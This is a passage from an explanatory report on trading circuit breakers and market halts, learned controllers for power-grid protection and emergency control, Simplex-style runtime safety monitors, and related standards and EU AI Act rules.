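Price-based halts do not detect a firm that is running up ruinous losses by trading near the market price. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large US broker, installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers. On the eighth, the update reactivated an old function that kept sending orders after customers' requests had been filled.

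Knight had no automatic stop for this. Its systems had sent 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but they were not designed as alarms and staff did not act on them. While looking for the fault, engineers removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, which made those servers fail in the same way. Stopping the orders took about 45 minutes. By then, 212 customer orders had produced more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

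Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected these positions, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block orders. The firm ended up with about $6.65 billion in long and short positions combined. If the positions had built up at a constant rate, they would have passed the limit within the first second.

The SEC's Market Access Rule already required brokers' systems to reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look erroneous in price or size, before they reach an exchange. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in 2013, in its first case under the rule. NYSE lists these controls, along with price bands and market-wide halts, among the protections the industry has added. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020) cites Knight and the 2010 crash among the events that showed the need for safeguards, but the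 two events needed different ones. A check inside Knight could have blocked its orders while leaving the rest of the market open.

### China in January 2016 and the United States in March 2020

China introduced a market-wide breaker on 1 January 2016. A fall of 5% in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7% closed the market for the day. The index triggered both halts on 4 January, the first trading day. On 7 January it fell 5% within 13 minutes of the opening. After the pause, the fall reached 7% in a minute or two, so the market was open for less than 15 minutes that day. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

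China's thresholds were too close together. After the first halt, a further fall of about two percentage points would stop trading until the next day, so anyone who might need to sell had reason to do so at once. In the US, the first two thresholds are six points apart. However, investors also had other reasons to sell that week, because China's currency was falling and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire.

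The US breaker had stopped trading on only one day before 2020, 27 October 1997. In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, it stopped trading four times in eight trading days, each time at the 7% level.

| Date | Time of halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, when investors had already had the night to think. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021), by the exchanges and their industry advisers, concluded that the breaker had worked as intended and had calmed the market without doing harm. It advised against changing the rule to avoid halts just after the opening.

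### Whether a threshold speeds up selling

Critics argue that a nearby threshold makes investors sell sooner, which pushes prices towards it. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, models it. MIT Sloan, where Chen teaches, quotes him asking whether the market needed to be paused so often during a major fundamental shock.

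In the model, optimistic investors borrow from pessimistic ones to buy shares. Suppose an optimist invests $100 of her own money and $300 of borrowed money. A 25% fall in the share price would wipe out her $100, but in an open market she can sell gradually as the price drops. She can't sell during a halt, and the price may be much lower when the market reopens. She therefore sells before the price reaches the threshold for a halt. The buyers are pessimists, who will pay only a lower price.

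Chen and his colleagues compare a model market with and without a circuit breaker. With a breaker, share prices are generally lower and more volatile, so the index is more likely to reach the threshold that triggers a halt, and this added risk grows as the index approaches it. The effect does not depend on panic, since all investors in the model are rational. But the model omits many of the problems halts are meant to address, such as bad data, software faults and buyers who need time to arrive. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy notes that models in which some traders know more than others give results more favourable to breakers.

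Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret. The Golub Center observes that prices in March 2020 seemed to fall faster as they neared the threshold. But the last move before a halt is always downward, whether or not the threshold attracts prices. Suppose an index rises or falls by 0.1 points each minute with equal probability. If a researcher looks only at the days when it reached −7%, the index will appear to have been heading there. A better test would compare these days with similar falls in a market without a threshold, or with days when the index came close and turned back.

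The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' industry body, studied trading in March 2020 and found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, the opposite of what the magnet effect predicts. It also found that selling pressure eased and prices became more informative after trading resumed. According to NYSE, as quoted by the Golub Center, the market stayed near the 7% level for most of the rest of the day on three of the four days with halts.

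Exchanges design and run these breakers, so they have an interest in this conclusion, and four halts in one crisis are a small sample. Even so, their evidence on trading behaviour is more direct than the pattern of prices. Chen's model is more convincing for China, where the second halt was close and would last for the rest of the day, than for the United States, where investors knew they could trade again in 15 minutes.

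### Halts in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, after the United States announced new tariffs, the S&P 500 fell 6% in a day, one percentage point short of the drop that triggers a halt. Indonesia's exchange stopped trading for 30 minutes on 8 April, after its index opened about 9% down.

A circuit breaker halted trading on Thailand's stock exchange on 4 March 2026, when a rise in gas prices hit power companies and the index fell 8.01%, according to Nation Thailand's *SET triggers circuit breaker after 8.01% plunge* (2026). The halt ran from 12:18 until the morning session ended at 12:30, and the market reopened at the usual time in the afternoon. According to the Thai news site MGR Online (2026), the exchange asked its members to keep program trading switched off until the close. This slowed trading to human speed for the whole afternoon.

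South Korea has by far the most experience with circuit breakers. Its main index, the KOSPI, triggered its sixth of the year on 7 July 2026, and only its twelfth ever, according to India Infoline's *Kospi Plunges Over 8%, Triggers Circuit Breaker* (2026). An eighth followed on 29 July, when investors sold shares in chip companies because they doubted that heavy spending on AI would pay off (The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026)). Another came on 15 October, and the index closed 7.57% down, slightly above the level that had triggered the halt, as UA.News' *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%* (2026) reports.

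The sidecar has operated even more often. Im (2026), in *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*, counts 49 activations on the KOSPI by 23 September, compared with 26 in 2008, the year of the financial crisis. Up to the end of August, it operated about once every three or four trading days. On 7 July the sidecar stopped program trading at 10:23, but the full circuit breaker operated anyway three and a half hours later.

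Im reports that market experts consider the sidecar outdated. Its rules date from 2001, when far less trading was automated, and they don't distinguish a real disruption from a brief gap between futures and share prices. Raising the 5% threshold would make the sidecar trigger less often, but would leave less room before the 8% circuit breaker in a sharp fall.

On 23 November the sidecar took effect for the second session in a row, with the KOSPI at 4,211 (The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026)). The index had lost nearly half its value since early July. Halts gave investors time on the worst days, but they were never meant to support prices when investors thought the companies were worth less.

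### Trading through the night

The US market-wide halts are designed for a trading day with an opening, a close and people at their desks in between. Optiver, a large trading firm, points out in *Market-wide circuit breakers* that coordinated rules don't apply outside regular hours. Overnight, E-mini futures have a price limit. Trading may continue at or above the limit, but no auction follows to find a new price. Optiver wants a halt and reopening instead, coordinated between futures and shares.

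This matters more as trading hours get longer. In November 2024 the SEC approved a new exchange, 24X, which planned to trade 23 hours each weekday, and the largest exchanges also want longer hours. WatersTechnology, a trade publication, reports that the committees running the shared US price feeds voted on such proposals but did not reach the required unanimous agreement. It also quotes the chief information officer of the trading firm Jump calling round-the-clock trading inevitable.

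With almost continuous trading, regulators would have to choose a new reference point for a 7% fall, because the previous close would be only an hour or so before the next opening. They would also have to consider who is available overnight, because a 15-minute halt at 3 a.m. in New York helps only if somebody with authority to risk the firm's money is watching. A global bank can pass this responsibility to its London office, where it is 8 a.m., as control rooms do at a shift change. A small fund would probably leave more to its software, which may be set to stop buying when prices fall sharply, as many firms' systems were on 6 May 2010.

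## Learned controllers in grid protection and emergency control

Trading halts, relays and load shedding schemes follow rules that people wrote in advance. In a learned controller, a machine learning algorithm fits the rule to examples. Grid researchers have tried such controllers on tasks ranging from identifying short circuits in milliseconds to rearranging substations over several minutes.

Most of this work uses one of two training methods. In supervised learning, an algorithm adjusts a neural network until its outputs match the correct answers supplied with the training examples. In reinforcement learning, the controller instead tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and learns to prefer actions that lead to a high total reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) points out that this trial and error cannot take place on a physical grid,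 so the controller must train in a simulator.

| Speed | Task | Input | Output | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Identify a short circuit | 48 currents and voltages over one cycle | Type of fault and faulted line | 20.5 ms |
| Seconds | Restore voltage by shedding load | 11 measurements over the last second | Which of three nodes lose 20% of their load | One decision every 0.1 s |
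| Minutes | Relieve overloaded lines | Loading of each line | A switching action, or none | One decision every 5 min |

### Identifying a short circuit in milliseconds

In *One-Cycle Fault Classification and Faulted-Line Identification on the PROTECT-90 Dataset*, Abukhousa, Qwbaiban and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on simulated faults in a 90 kV grid with three substations in a row and two parallel lines between neighbours. A relay at each end of each line records three currents and three voltages 6,400 times a second. For one cycle of the alternating current, the network receives 48 signals × 128 samples = 6,144 numbers.

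The network outputs a probability for each of four types of fault, such as one wire touching the ground or two wires touching each other. In a separate task, it outputs a probability for each of the four lines. Training tries to minimise the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right answer. The loss is 0.11 if that probability was 90% and 2.3 if it was 10%, so training corrects confident mistakes most strongly.

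Abukhousa and colleagues tested the network on 1,230 simulated faults kept out of training, then repeated the work with fewer measurements.

| Measurements available | Correct type of fault | Correct line |
|---|---|---|
| All 48 | 99.84% | 100% |
| 24 currents | 99.84% | 100% |
| 24 voltages | 99.59% | 53.09% |
| 6 from a single relay | 99.11% | 65.12% |

Parallel lines end at the same substations, so the voltages there are much the same whichever line has the fault. A score near 50% is roughly what a network would get if it could identify the affected pair but had to guess between the two lines. A simpler type of network did no better, which suggests that the voltages didn't contain the information needed to tell the lines apart. Conventional differential relays instead use currents to identify the faulted line.

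The decision takes 20.53 milliseconds, of which 20 are spent collecting one cycle of measurements and 0.53 on the neural network's calculation. With a quarter of a cycle, the total falls to 5.59 milliseconds and accuracy hardly changes. If the breaker then needs 50 milliseconds to interrupt the current, the fault would be cleared after about 56 milliseconds instead of 70.

Timing in the test starts at the exact moment of the fault, which the PROTECT-90 dataset supplies. A real relay first has to detect a disturbance and decide whether it is a fault. In the 2003 blackout, distance relays treated overloaded lines as faulted ones. PROTECT-90 contains only faults, so it cannot show whether a learned relay would avoid that mistake. Its simulated measurements also have no noise or instrument errors.

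Real instruments fail, and their messages to a control centre can get lost. Oelhaf, Pashaei and colleagues studied these problems on a similar simulated grid with 9,022 faults in *Robustness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Fault Classification and Localization* (2025). Their networks used 50 milliseconds of data to identify the type of fault and estimate its position along the line. The F1 score in the table combines missed and false identifications, and a perfect score is 1.

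| Condition | F1 score for type of fault | Average error in position, as a share of line length |
|---|---|---|
| Complete data | 0.99 | 7.8% |
| No voltages | 0.99 | 13.4% |
| No currents | 0.99 | 20.6% |
| One of the three phases missing | 0.85 to 0.87 | About 9.8% |
| 100 samples a second instead of 6,400 | 0.89 | 14.7% |

If faults are spread evenly along a line, always guessing the middle gives an average error of about 25%, so without currents the network's estimate of position is nearly useless. Gaps of up to 20 milliseconds in the data made almost no difference. Losing the middle substation doubled the error in position to 15.9%. Even with complete data, the 7.8% error is about 4 km on a 50 km line, accurate enough to help a repair crew but not to replace a relay that has to decide which breakers to open.

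### Shedding load within seconds

After a relay clears a short circuit, the voltage can stay low for several seconds because air-conditioner motors stall during the dip and then draw a heavy current. Utilities protect against this with relays that disconnect blocks of customers when the local voltage stays too low. These relays act without information from other substations, so together they may disconnect more customers than necessary. A central computer could coordinate them through model predictive control, which uses a model of the grid to calculate the best response, but the calculation is slow.

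Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Power System Emergency Control using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller to disconnect load during emergencies on a simulated grid with 39 nodes. Every tenth of a second, the controller receives eight voltages and the share of load still connected at three nodes. It also keeps the readings from the previous nine steps, since one reading cannot show whether the voltage is recovering. At each of the three nodes, it can disconnect 20% of the original load or do nothing, giving eight possible combinations.

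The reward reflects a standard that requires the voltage to return to 80% of normal within 0.33 seconds, 90% within 0.5 seconds and 95% within 1.5 seconds. If one node is at 85% when the standard requires 90%, the controller loses 260 × 0.05 = 13 points at each step. Disconnecting 40 MW subtracts 150 × 0.4 = 60 points, if one unit of power is 100 MW, as is usual in such models. Disconnecting that load therefore improves the total reward only if it prevents about five such steps, or half a second of low voltage at one node. Any voltage still below 95% four seconds after the fault subtracts 1,000 points.

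A neural network estimates the total future reward for each of the eight actions, and the controller chooses the action with the highest estimate. For example, if the network's estimate for an action is −100, the next step brings a reward of −13, and the best estimate from there is −60, the updated total is −73, ignoring a small discount on later rewards. The algorithm then moves the original estimate towards −73. Training took 1.2 million steps and 21 hours, with faults at three places on the grid.

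Huang and colleagues then tested 960 scenarios with other load levels, 30 fault locations and different fault durations. In 462 of them, the voltage would not have recovered without load shedding. In about half of these, they also changed the behaviour of the air-conditioner motors by 10% without correcting the model that the model predictive controller used.

| Compared with | Scenarios | Share in which the learned controller earned more reward |
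|---|---|---|
| Conventional relays | 462 | 92% |
| Model predictive control, accurate model | 229 | 57% |
| Model predictive control, motors 10% different | 233 | 91% |

For an eight-second event, the learned controller needed 0.13 seconds of computing, while model predictive control needed 23.7 seconds, much longer than the event itself. In one scenario with heavy load, the relays disconnected about 135 MW more than the learned controller at two nodes, and the voltage had still not recovered after three seconds. Adding 1% random noise to the measurements did not change the learned controller's decisions.

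The comparison favours the controller over the relays because both are scored by the reward that the controller spent 21 hours learning to maximise. Even so, the relays scored higher in 36 scenarios. The variations left the layout of the grid unchanged, although a real emergency often begins with the loss of lines. Huang and colleagues call their controller model-free, but it learned from a simulator, and they acknowledge that any simulator differs from the real grid. The voltage limits are only penalties in the reward, so they discourage bad actions without ruling them out. Later work, such as *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency LoadShedding of Power Systems* (2020), has looked for safer ways to train such controllers.

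The same method can control equipment at power stations. A large resistor can absorb some of the power that generators can't deliver during a fault. Huang and colleagues trained a controller to switch a 400 MW resistor on and off in a grid with four generators. The grid stayed stable in all 220 test scenarios, with faults of up to 0.7 seconds, whereas it could withstand a fault of at most 0.583 seconds without the resistor. Protection normally clears a fault in less than a tenth of a second, so these tests represent cases where the normal protection has failed.

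A controller trained under one set of grid conditions can perform poorly when those conditions change. In *Learning and Fast Adaptation for Grid Emergency Control*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained controllers that adapt quickly to new operating conditions. They report better results than ordinary reinforcement learning and model predictive control on a simulated grid with 300 nodes.

The 2019 paper cites the 2011 blackout in the US Southwest as a case where operators had too little time. It suggests that a controller with such a short computing time would let operators verify its actions when necessary. That is hard to reconcile with a controller that decides every tenth of a second and has to restore the voltage within 1.5 seconds. An operator could check its settings beforehand or its record afterwards, but not its actions as it takes them.

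### Switching lines and substations within minutes

Five minutes is enough for an operator to consider a proposal. Operators can relieve an overloaded line by changing how lines connect inside a substation, which sends power along other routes. This costs far less than paying power stations to change their output, but there are too many possible combinations to try them all.

The French grid operator RTE started the "Learning to Run a Power Network" competitions in 2019 to test whether learned controllers could choose suitable changes to a grid's topology. The first contest used a simulated grid with 14 substations and showed that real-time control of this kind was possible. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) also found a large gap between the entries and the best achievable result.

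*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 contest, which attracted more than 300 participants and used grids based on a standard 118-node network. A program ran the grid in five-minute steps for a week, choosing among more than 70,000 switching actions and adjusting power stations. Lines that stayed overloaded too long disconnected automatically, and the run ended if any customers lost their supply.

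The organisers scored each program on 24 different weeks. Doing nothing earned 0 points, completing the week earned 80, and reducing costs could add another 20. In one track, an opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. In the other, the share of renewable energy differed from the shares in training.

| | Opponent disconnects lines | Unfamiliar share of renewables |
|---|---|---|
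| Winner | 59.3 (reinforcement learning) | 51.1 (reinforcement learning) |
| Runner-up | 46.9 (reinforcement learning) | 49.3 (written rules) |
| Weeks that no program completed | 9 of 24 | 7 of 24 |

The team from the Chinese company Baidu won both tracks. It trained its controller with a reward based only on how long the grid survived. The runner-up in the renewables track used no learning. It simulated up to 200 promising actions and chose among them. A similar program came fifth in the other track with 41.4 points, 18 behind Baidu. Learning therefore helped a good deal against an opponent but very little with an unfamiliar mix of power stations.

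All the learned programs in the top ten also simulated their proposed actions before choosing one. Marot and colleagues interpret this as a lack of full trust in the learned part. The organisers allowed 30 minutes of computing for all 24 weeks, or about 37 milliseconds per step, so the programs were easily fast enough for a real control room.

In the track with an opponent, nearly all the weeks that every program failed were in winter, when demand is high. In the other track, all such weeks had renewable shares of 27% or 32%, while training had covered shares of 10% to 30%. The failures at 27% show that a condition inside the training range can still be too hard, though it's possible that no sequence of actions could have prevented failure in some of those weeks.

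Later contests added batteries and more renewable energy, as *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) explains. The 2022 winner was based on AlphaZero, a method developed for board games. It searches possible sequences of actions in a simulator and explores the promising ones further. A program that combined reinforcement learning with written rules won a rerun in 2023.

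In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) examined why the search method works, using the 14-substation grid from the first contest. Their controller starts to search when a line reaches 98% of its limit and runs up to 250 simulations for each decision. It chooses from 203 distinct actions. Each test lasts up to 8,064 steps, or 28 days.

| Controller | Average share of the 28 days survived |
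|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 10.5% |
| Earlier reinforcement learning controller with written rules | 91.8% |
| Search, with the 2022 winner's reward | 92.8% |
| Search, with a reward only for survival | 98.4% |

A reward that combined several goals did much worse. The controller also learned fastest when its only input was line loading, with no voltages or other data. Without learned estimates to guide its search, it still survived almost 90% of the time, so much of its skill comes from the simulator. The rule-based runner-up in 2020 also got much of its skill from the simulator. An operator who used such a controller would depend on how closely the simulator matched the grid.

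Zetto and colleagues consider the 14-substation benchmark effectively solved. Their figures somewhat overstate performance because they are the best points reached during training, averaged over four runs. Training took about 40 million steps, compared with roughly 100,000 for the earlier controller. They call the grid a sandbox because real transmission networks have thousands of nodes. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, covers test grids with 5 to 118 substations.

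Other work from 2025 and 2026 has widened the range of tasks. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (2026) trains one controller both to keep lines within their limits, including after the loss of any one element, and to damp oscillations. *Topology-Aware Reinforcement Learning over Graphs for Resilient Power Distribution Networks* (2026) deals with outages on local networks. Its controller, which received extra information about the network's shape, supplied 4% to 6% more energy and had 6% to 8% fewer voltage violations than a similar learned controller without that information. The comparison did not include an operator or a conventional scheme. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a review, lists a large language model that proposes switching plans for local networks.

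### Rare faults, false data and unrepeatable results

Protection has to work during rare events. *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2023), a report by PSRC, an IEEE committee of relay engineers, gives figures for State Grid, China's largest grid company. It had about 2,000 faults in a year on 620,000 km of high-voltage lines, an average of one a year for a 310 km line. Collecting a reasonable variety of faults from that line alone to train a neural network would take decades.

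Engineers can add records from other lines to the training data, but these may have different patterns. They can also simulate any number of faults, but real faults often look different. PSRC warns that learned methods tend to perform poorly on patterns missing from their training, whereas a conventional relay fails in ways that engineers can predict and correct. A change to the grid may also require retraining, which could temporarily take the relay out of service.

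A protection scheme that is right 99.9% of the time may still be far too unreliable. PSRC estimates that if a large grid used such a scheme everywhere, it would operate wrongly or fail to operate dozens of times each day. The neural network of Abukhousa and colleagues misidentified the type of two of 1,230 faults, on clean data from a single small grid. That is a good result for a first benchmark, but existing relays set a much higher standard.

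PSRC also questions replacing relays that work. It sees no clear reason why a learned method would do better if it uses the same measurements and patterns as a conventional relay, or why anyone should trust one that uses abstract patterns with no clear connection to the physics. The committee sees more promise in problems that lack good physical models, such as finding a fallen wire that draws too little current for an ordinary relay to detect.

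An attacker might also tamper with the measurements. Small, deliberately chosen changes can alter a neural network's output even when random changes of the same size do not, so the noise test by Huang and colleagues does not cover this risk. *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Emergency Control* examines this risk in power grids. The opponent in the 2020 competition disconnected lines but did not falsify data, and Abukhousa and colleagues leave attacks on measurements to future work.

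Many published results are hard to check. *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection* (2025), as cited by Abukhousa and colleagues, found that only a small fraction of studies release their data or use public data. Studies also differ in how long they wait before deciding and which measurements they assume, so two studies that both report 99% accuracy may have tested tasks of very different difficulty. PROTECT-90, released in July 2026, should make comparisons easier. Zetto and colleagues say they published their code because none was available for grid controllers that use this kind of search. Public tests don't remove the problem entirely. In 2020, one team tuned its program so closely to the trial weeks that it lost 10 points on the final weeks.

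### What runs on real grids

PSRC identified two applications in real use in October 2023.

| Stage | Example | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Fault identification, emergency load shedding, competition programs | Nobody, since no real grid is involved |
| Experimental set-up | Real-time estimate of how close a 14-node test grid is to voltage collapse | A display shows the estimate |
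| Offline use | Choosing relay settings, planning studies | Engineers decide |
| Automatic use on a real grid | Detecting whether an arc has gone out before a line recloses | The relay |

The automatic application is a small neural network inside a commercial relay. When a fault affects only one of a line's three wires, breakers can disconnect that wire alone and reconnect it about a second later. The two live wires sometimes keep a weak arc burning on the disconnected one. If the breakers reconnect the wire while the arc is still burning, the fault continues and the whole line trips.

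The manufacturer trained the network to recognise the arc from the voltage on the open wire. Most of the examples were simulated, but customers around the world supplied many recordings of real arcs. The relay uses a weighted combination of the network's result and those of conventional algorithms. In one case that PSRC describes, the wait before reclosing could have been 0.5 seconds instead of 1.2. The network is not involved in clearing the original fault, so a mistake would at worst cause a failed reclosure or an unnecessary wait.

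The other application in use helps a utility choose settings for distance relays. It uses an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best settings found so far and keeps the improvements. Engineers can check the resulting numbers before entering them in a conventional relay.

PSRC described wider deployment as being at a very early stage. Its survey covers only applications known to the working group and is now three years old, so others may be running. Later research still describes deployment as a future step. *RL2Grid* (2025), which presents a set of test tasks designed with major grid operators, says more realistic simulators are needed before learned controllers can be deployed.

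Utilities are using learned models in planning. In January 2026, ThinkLabs AI (2026) announced results with Southern California Edison, whose engineers take 30 to 35 days to study a request for a new connection. The company, which supplies the models, reports that they can analyse a year of hourly power flows on more than 100 circuits in under three minutes and write a report in under 90 seconds. The system proposes solutions but does not operate any equipment.

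The US government is paying for similar work. POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* reports that several of the 278 research projects the Department of Energy announced on 22 July 2026 concern grid operations. Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory said that operators today analyse only a handful of the billions of situations that could arise. His models estimate power flows up to a thousand times faster than conventional calculations. If the models are accurate enough, operators could examine many more possible failures before they happen.

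Marot and colleagues also expect learned programs to assist operators rather than act as autonomous controllers. An assistant's advice is useful only if the operator can judge it in the time available. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) separates this problem from performance, because a controller that does well on a benchmark may still give recommendations an operator can't audit.

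## Limits placed on learned controllers and the division between fast and slow layers

Nobody can list every situation in which a neural network will choose a bad action, so engineers using one on real equipment restrict what its output can do. These restrictions also bear on the wider worry that learned controllers will blur the boundary between fast automatic layers and slower human ones.

### From a fixed relay to a check on every command

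The simplest safeguard is a conventional relay behind the learned controller. If the controller lets the voltage or current pass the relay's setting, the relay trips. The relay needs its own sensor, because a faulty shared one would give both devices wrong readings, as happened at Buncefield, where a stuck gauge fed both the display and the alarms. Even a correct trip removes a line or a generator from service, so a controller that often causes trips is harmful.

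Designers can also restrict the controller's choice of actions. The load shedding controller of Huang and colleagues could only disconnect load at three nodes, in blocks of 20%. The designer still has to cap the total load disconnected, because a controller that may disconnect 20% of a node's original load every tenth of a second can disconnect all of it in half a second. A short list of actions may leave out one that an emergency requires.

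A permitted action can still be dangerous at the wrong moment, so runtime assurance checks each command as the controller issues it. The best-known version is Simplex, which Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. A 1998 paper presented it as a way to upgrade control software safely while the equipment keeps running. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

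Sha illustrated the principle with sorting. A fast but unproven program sorts a list, and a simple check confirms that the result is in order. If it is not, a slow program that has been proved correct sorts the list again. The answer is correct even if the fast program is faulty, and the slow program guarantees a minimum speed.

A control system can't redo a bad command in this way, because the equipment has already moved. The check has to come first. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule as a formula:

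u_act = u_des if the predicted next state is in C_S, and u_b otherwise

Here u_des is the command the main controller proposes, u_b is the backup's command, and u_act is the command that reaches the equipment. C_S is the set of safe states.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) also describes filters that alter a command instead of replacing it. Such a filter keeps the system safe while staying as close as possible to the proposed command. The main controller can be a neural network or, as in the F-16's ground collision avoidance system, a person. Engineers have to verify only the monitor and the backup, and according to Hobbs and colleagues, they need not repeat this work when the main controller changes. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

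### Switching while the backup can still recover

The difficult part is defining a safe state. It must be a state from which the backup can still recover. As an example of an unsafe state, Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, but its brakes can no longer prevent the crash.

Suppose a learned controller sets the flow into a 10,000-litre tank every five seconds, up to 800 litres a minute. The backup is a valve that takes 20 seconds to close, and the designer cautiously assumes that the flow stays the same until the valve is fully closed. At full flow, 67 litres enter between decisions and another 267 while the valve closes.

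| Level now (litres) | Level in 5 s at full flow | Level after the valve then closes | Simplex monitor | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,650 | 9,717 | 9,983 | Passes the command | Passes the command |
| 9,717 | 9,783 | 10,050 | Closes the valve | Cuts the flow to 680 litres a minute |

The Simplex monitor starts to close the valve at 9,717 litres, and the level stops rising at 9,983 litres. A monitor that checked only whether the tank would overflow in the next five seconds would not start closing the valve until 9,983 litres, and 250 litres would spill.

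The right moment to switch depends on the flow. At 200 litres a minute, the tank can safely reach 9,917 litres before the valve has to start closing. A fixed level switch must be set for full flow, so it must trip at 9,733 litres at the latest. The monitor lets the controller fill the tank higher when the flow is below full, but it requires a model of the tank and a second measurement.

The filter allows the highest flow from which the valve could still recover. It permits 680 litres a minute when the tank holds 9,717 litres, 544 five seconds later, and a fifth less at each step after that. The tank fills more and more slowly and never overflows. This avoids a shutdown but can leave the tank almost full, with little margin for error.

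Small errors use up the margin of either design. The tank can overflow by 50 litres if the level reading reaches the Simplex monitor five seconds late, or if the valve has slowed with age from 20 to 25 seconds. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a safety guarantee is invalid when the real system differs significantly from the model it is based on.

### A test on a simulated microgrid

Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, tested a Simplex monitor on a microgrid, a small local grid that can run alone or connected to the main one. A neural network controlled the voltage of a solar array's inverter, with a conventional droop controller as the backup. The monitor had to keep the voltage within 3% of 480 volts. The controllers issued a new command every 3.2 milliseconds.

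The monitor uses a barrier certificate, a function that is positive only in states from which the backup provably keeps the voltage within its limits. In each period, the monitor estimates the function's value one period later and subtracts the largest possible error in that estimate. The backup takes over if the result is zero or less, or if the state might leave the range that the error calculation covers. The network regains control once the monitor predicts no new switch for a few periods.

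To see how early the monitor would act, Damare and colleagues replaced the network with a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage. The monitor switched at 492.1 volts on average, about three periods, or nine milliseconds, before the voltage would have crossed the 494.4-volt limit.

| Microgrid | Network's time to reach target voltage | Droop controller's time | Harmful states found from 100,000 starting states |
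|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, connected to the main grid | 67.5 ms | 102.3 ms | 8 |
| Solar and diesel, running alone | 76.8 ms | 108.8 ms | 6 |
| Solar, diesel and battery, running alone | 81.1 ms | 115.7 ms | 5 |

The network was about a third faster than the droop controller, and the monitor never intervened in the ordinary runs. Damare and colleagues then used an attack algorithm to search for states in which the network would issue a dangerous command. All 19 states they found led to a voltage violation when the network ran alone, and none did with the monitor.

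In the attack test, the monitor received correct measurements, so the test does not cover an attacker who falsifies the measurements too. The proof also assumes a model without noise, and Damare and colleagues leave noise to future work. Their model's voltages differed from those of a more detailed simulator by at most 0.21%, but a real microgrid would probably differ more.

The test also showed the advantage of running the monitor close to the equipment. The network ran on an off-campus computer, and its commands took 4.34 milliseconds to return, so each arrived one period late. The monitor ran inside the simulator and did not have this delay.

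### Safety standards and grid guidance

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a technical report, so it gives guidance but sets no requirements. It notes that mature functional safety standards do not yet deal with AI and that some explicitly forbid it. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. A neural network that identifies short circuits would belong to the first category, the microgrid monitor to the second, and software that chooses relay settings to the third.

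A more formal series of specifications, TS 22440, will follow. BSI, the British standards body, says its scope is unchanged. The part with application examples was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project record.

North American grid rules have no equivalent. The American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, reports that NERC has released a non-binding white paper on machine learning in real-time operations. HSI's *AI in the Control Room*, a blog post by a training company, says that NERC's cybersecurity standards were not written for systems that learn or change often. A neural network would also be harder to check against the relay standard PRC-023. Engineers can check a conventional relay by reading its settings, but a neural network has no single setting to read, so they would presumably have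 to test it over the whole range of loads and voltages.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. These include AI intended as a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as the supply of electricity, gas, water and heating. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of draft guidelines from the European Commission, describes this category as narrow because a system has to meet several conditions at once.

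The duties for this category now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes this as a fixed date that does not depend on whether technical standards are ready. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so it is open to dispute whether retraining counts as a design change.

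The amending law also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) explains that, under the old definition, a system could qualify if its purpose was safety or if its failure would endanger people or property. Recital 7 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) ties the safety function to the provider's stated purpose and excludes systems intended solely for user assistance, performance optimisation or automation.

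A learned load shedding controller is meant to prevent harm, so it probably belongs in the high-risk class. A program that switches lines to save money is harder to classify, because its provider can describe it as an optimiser even though a bad switching action could overload a line.

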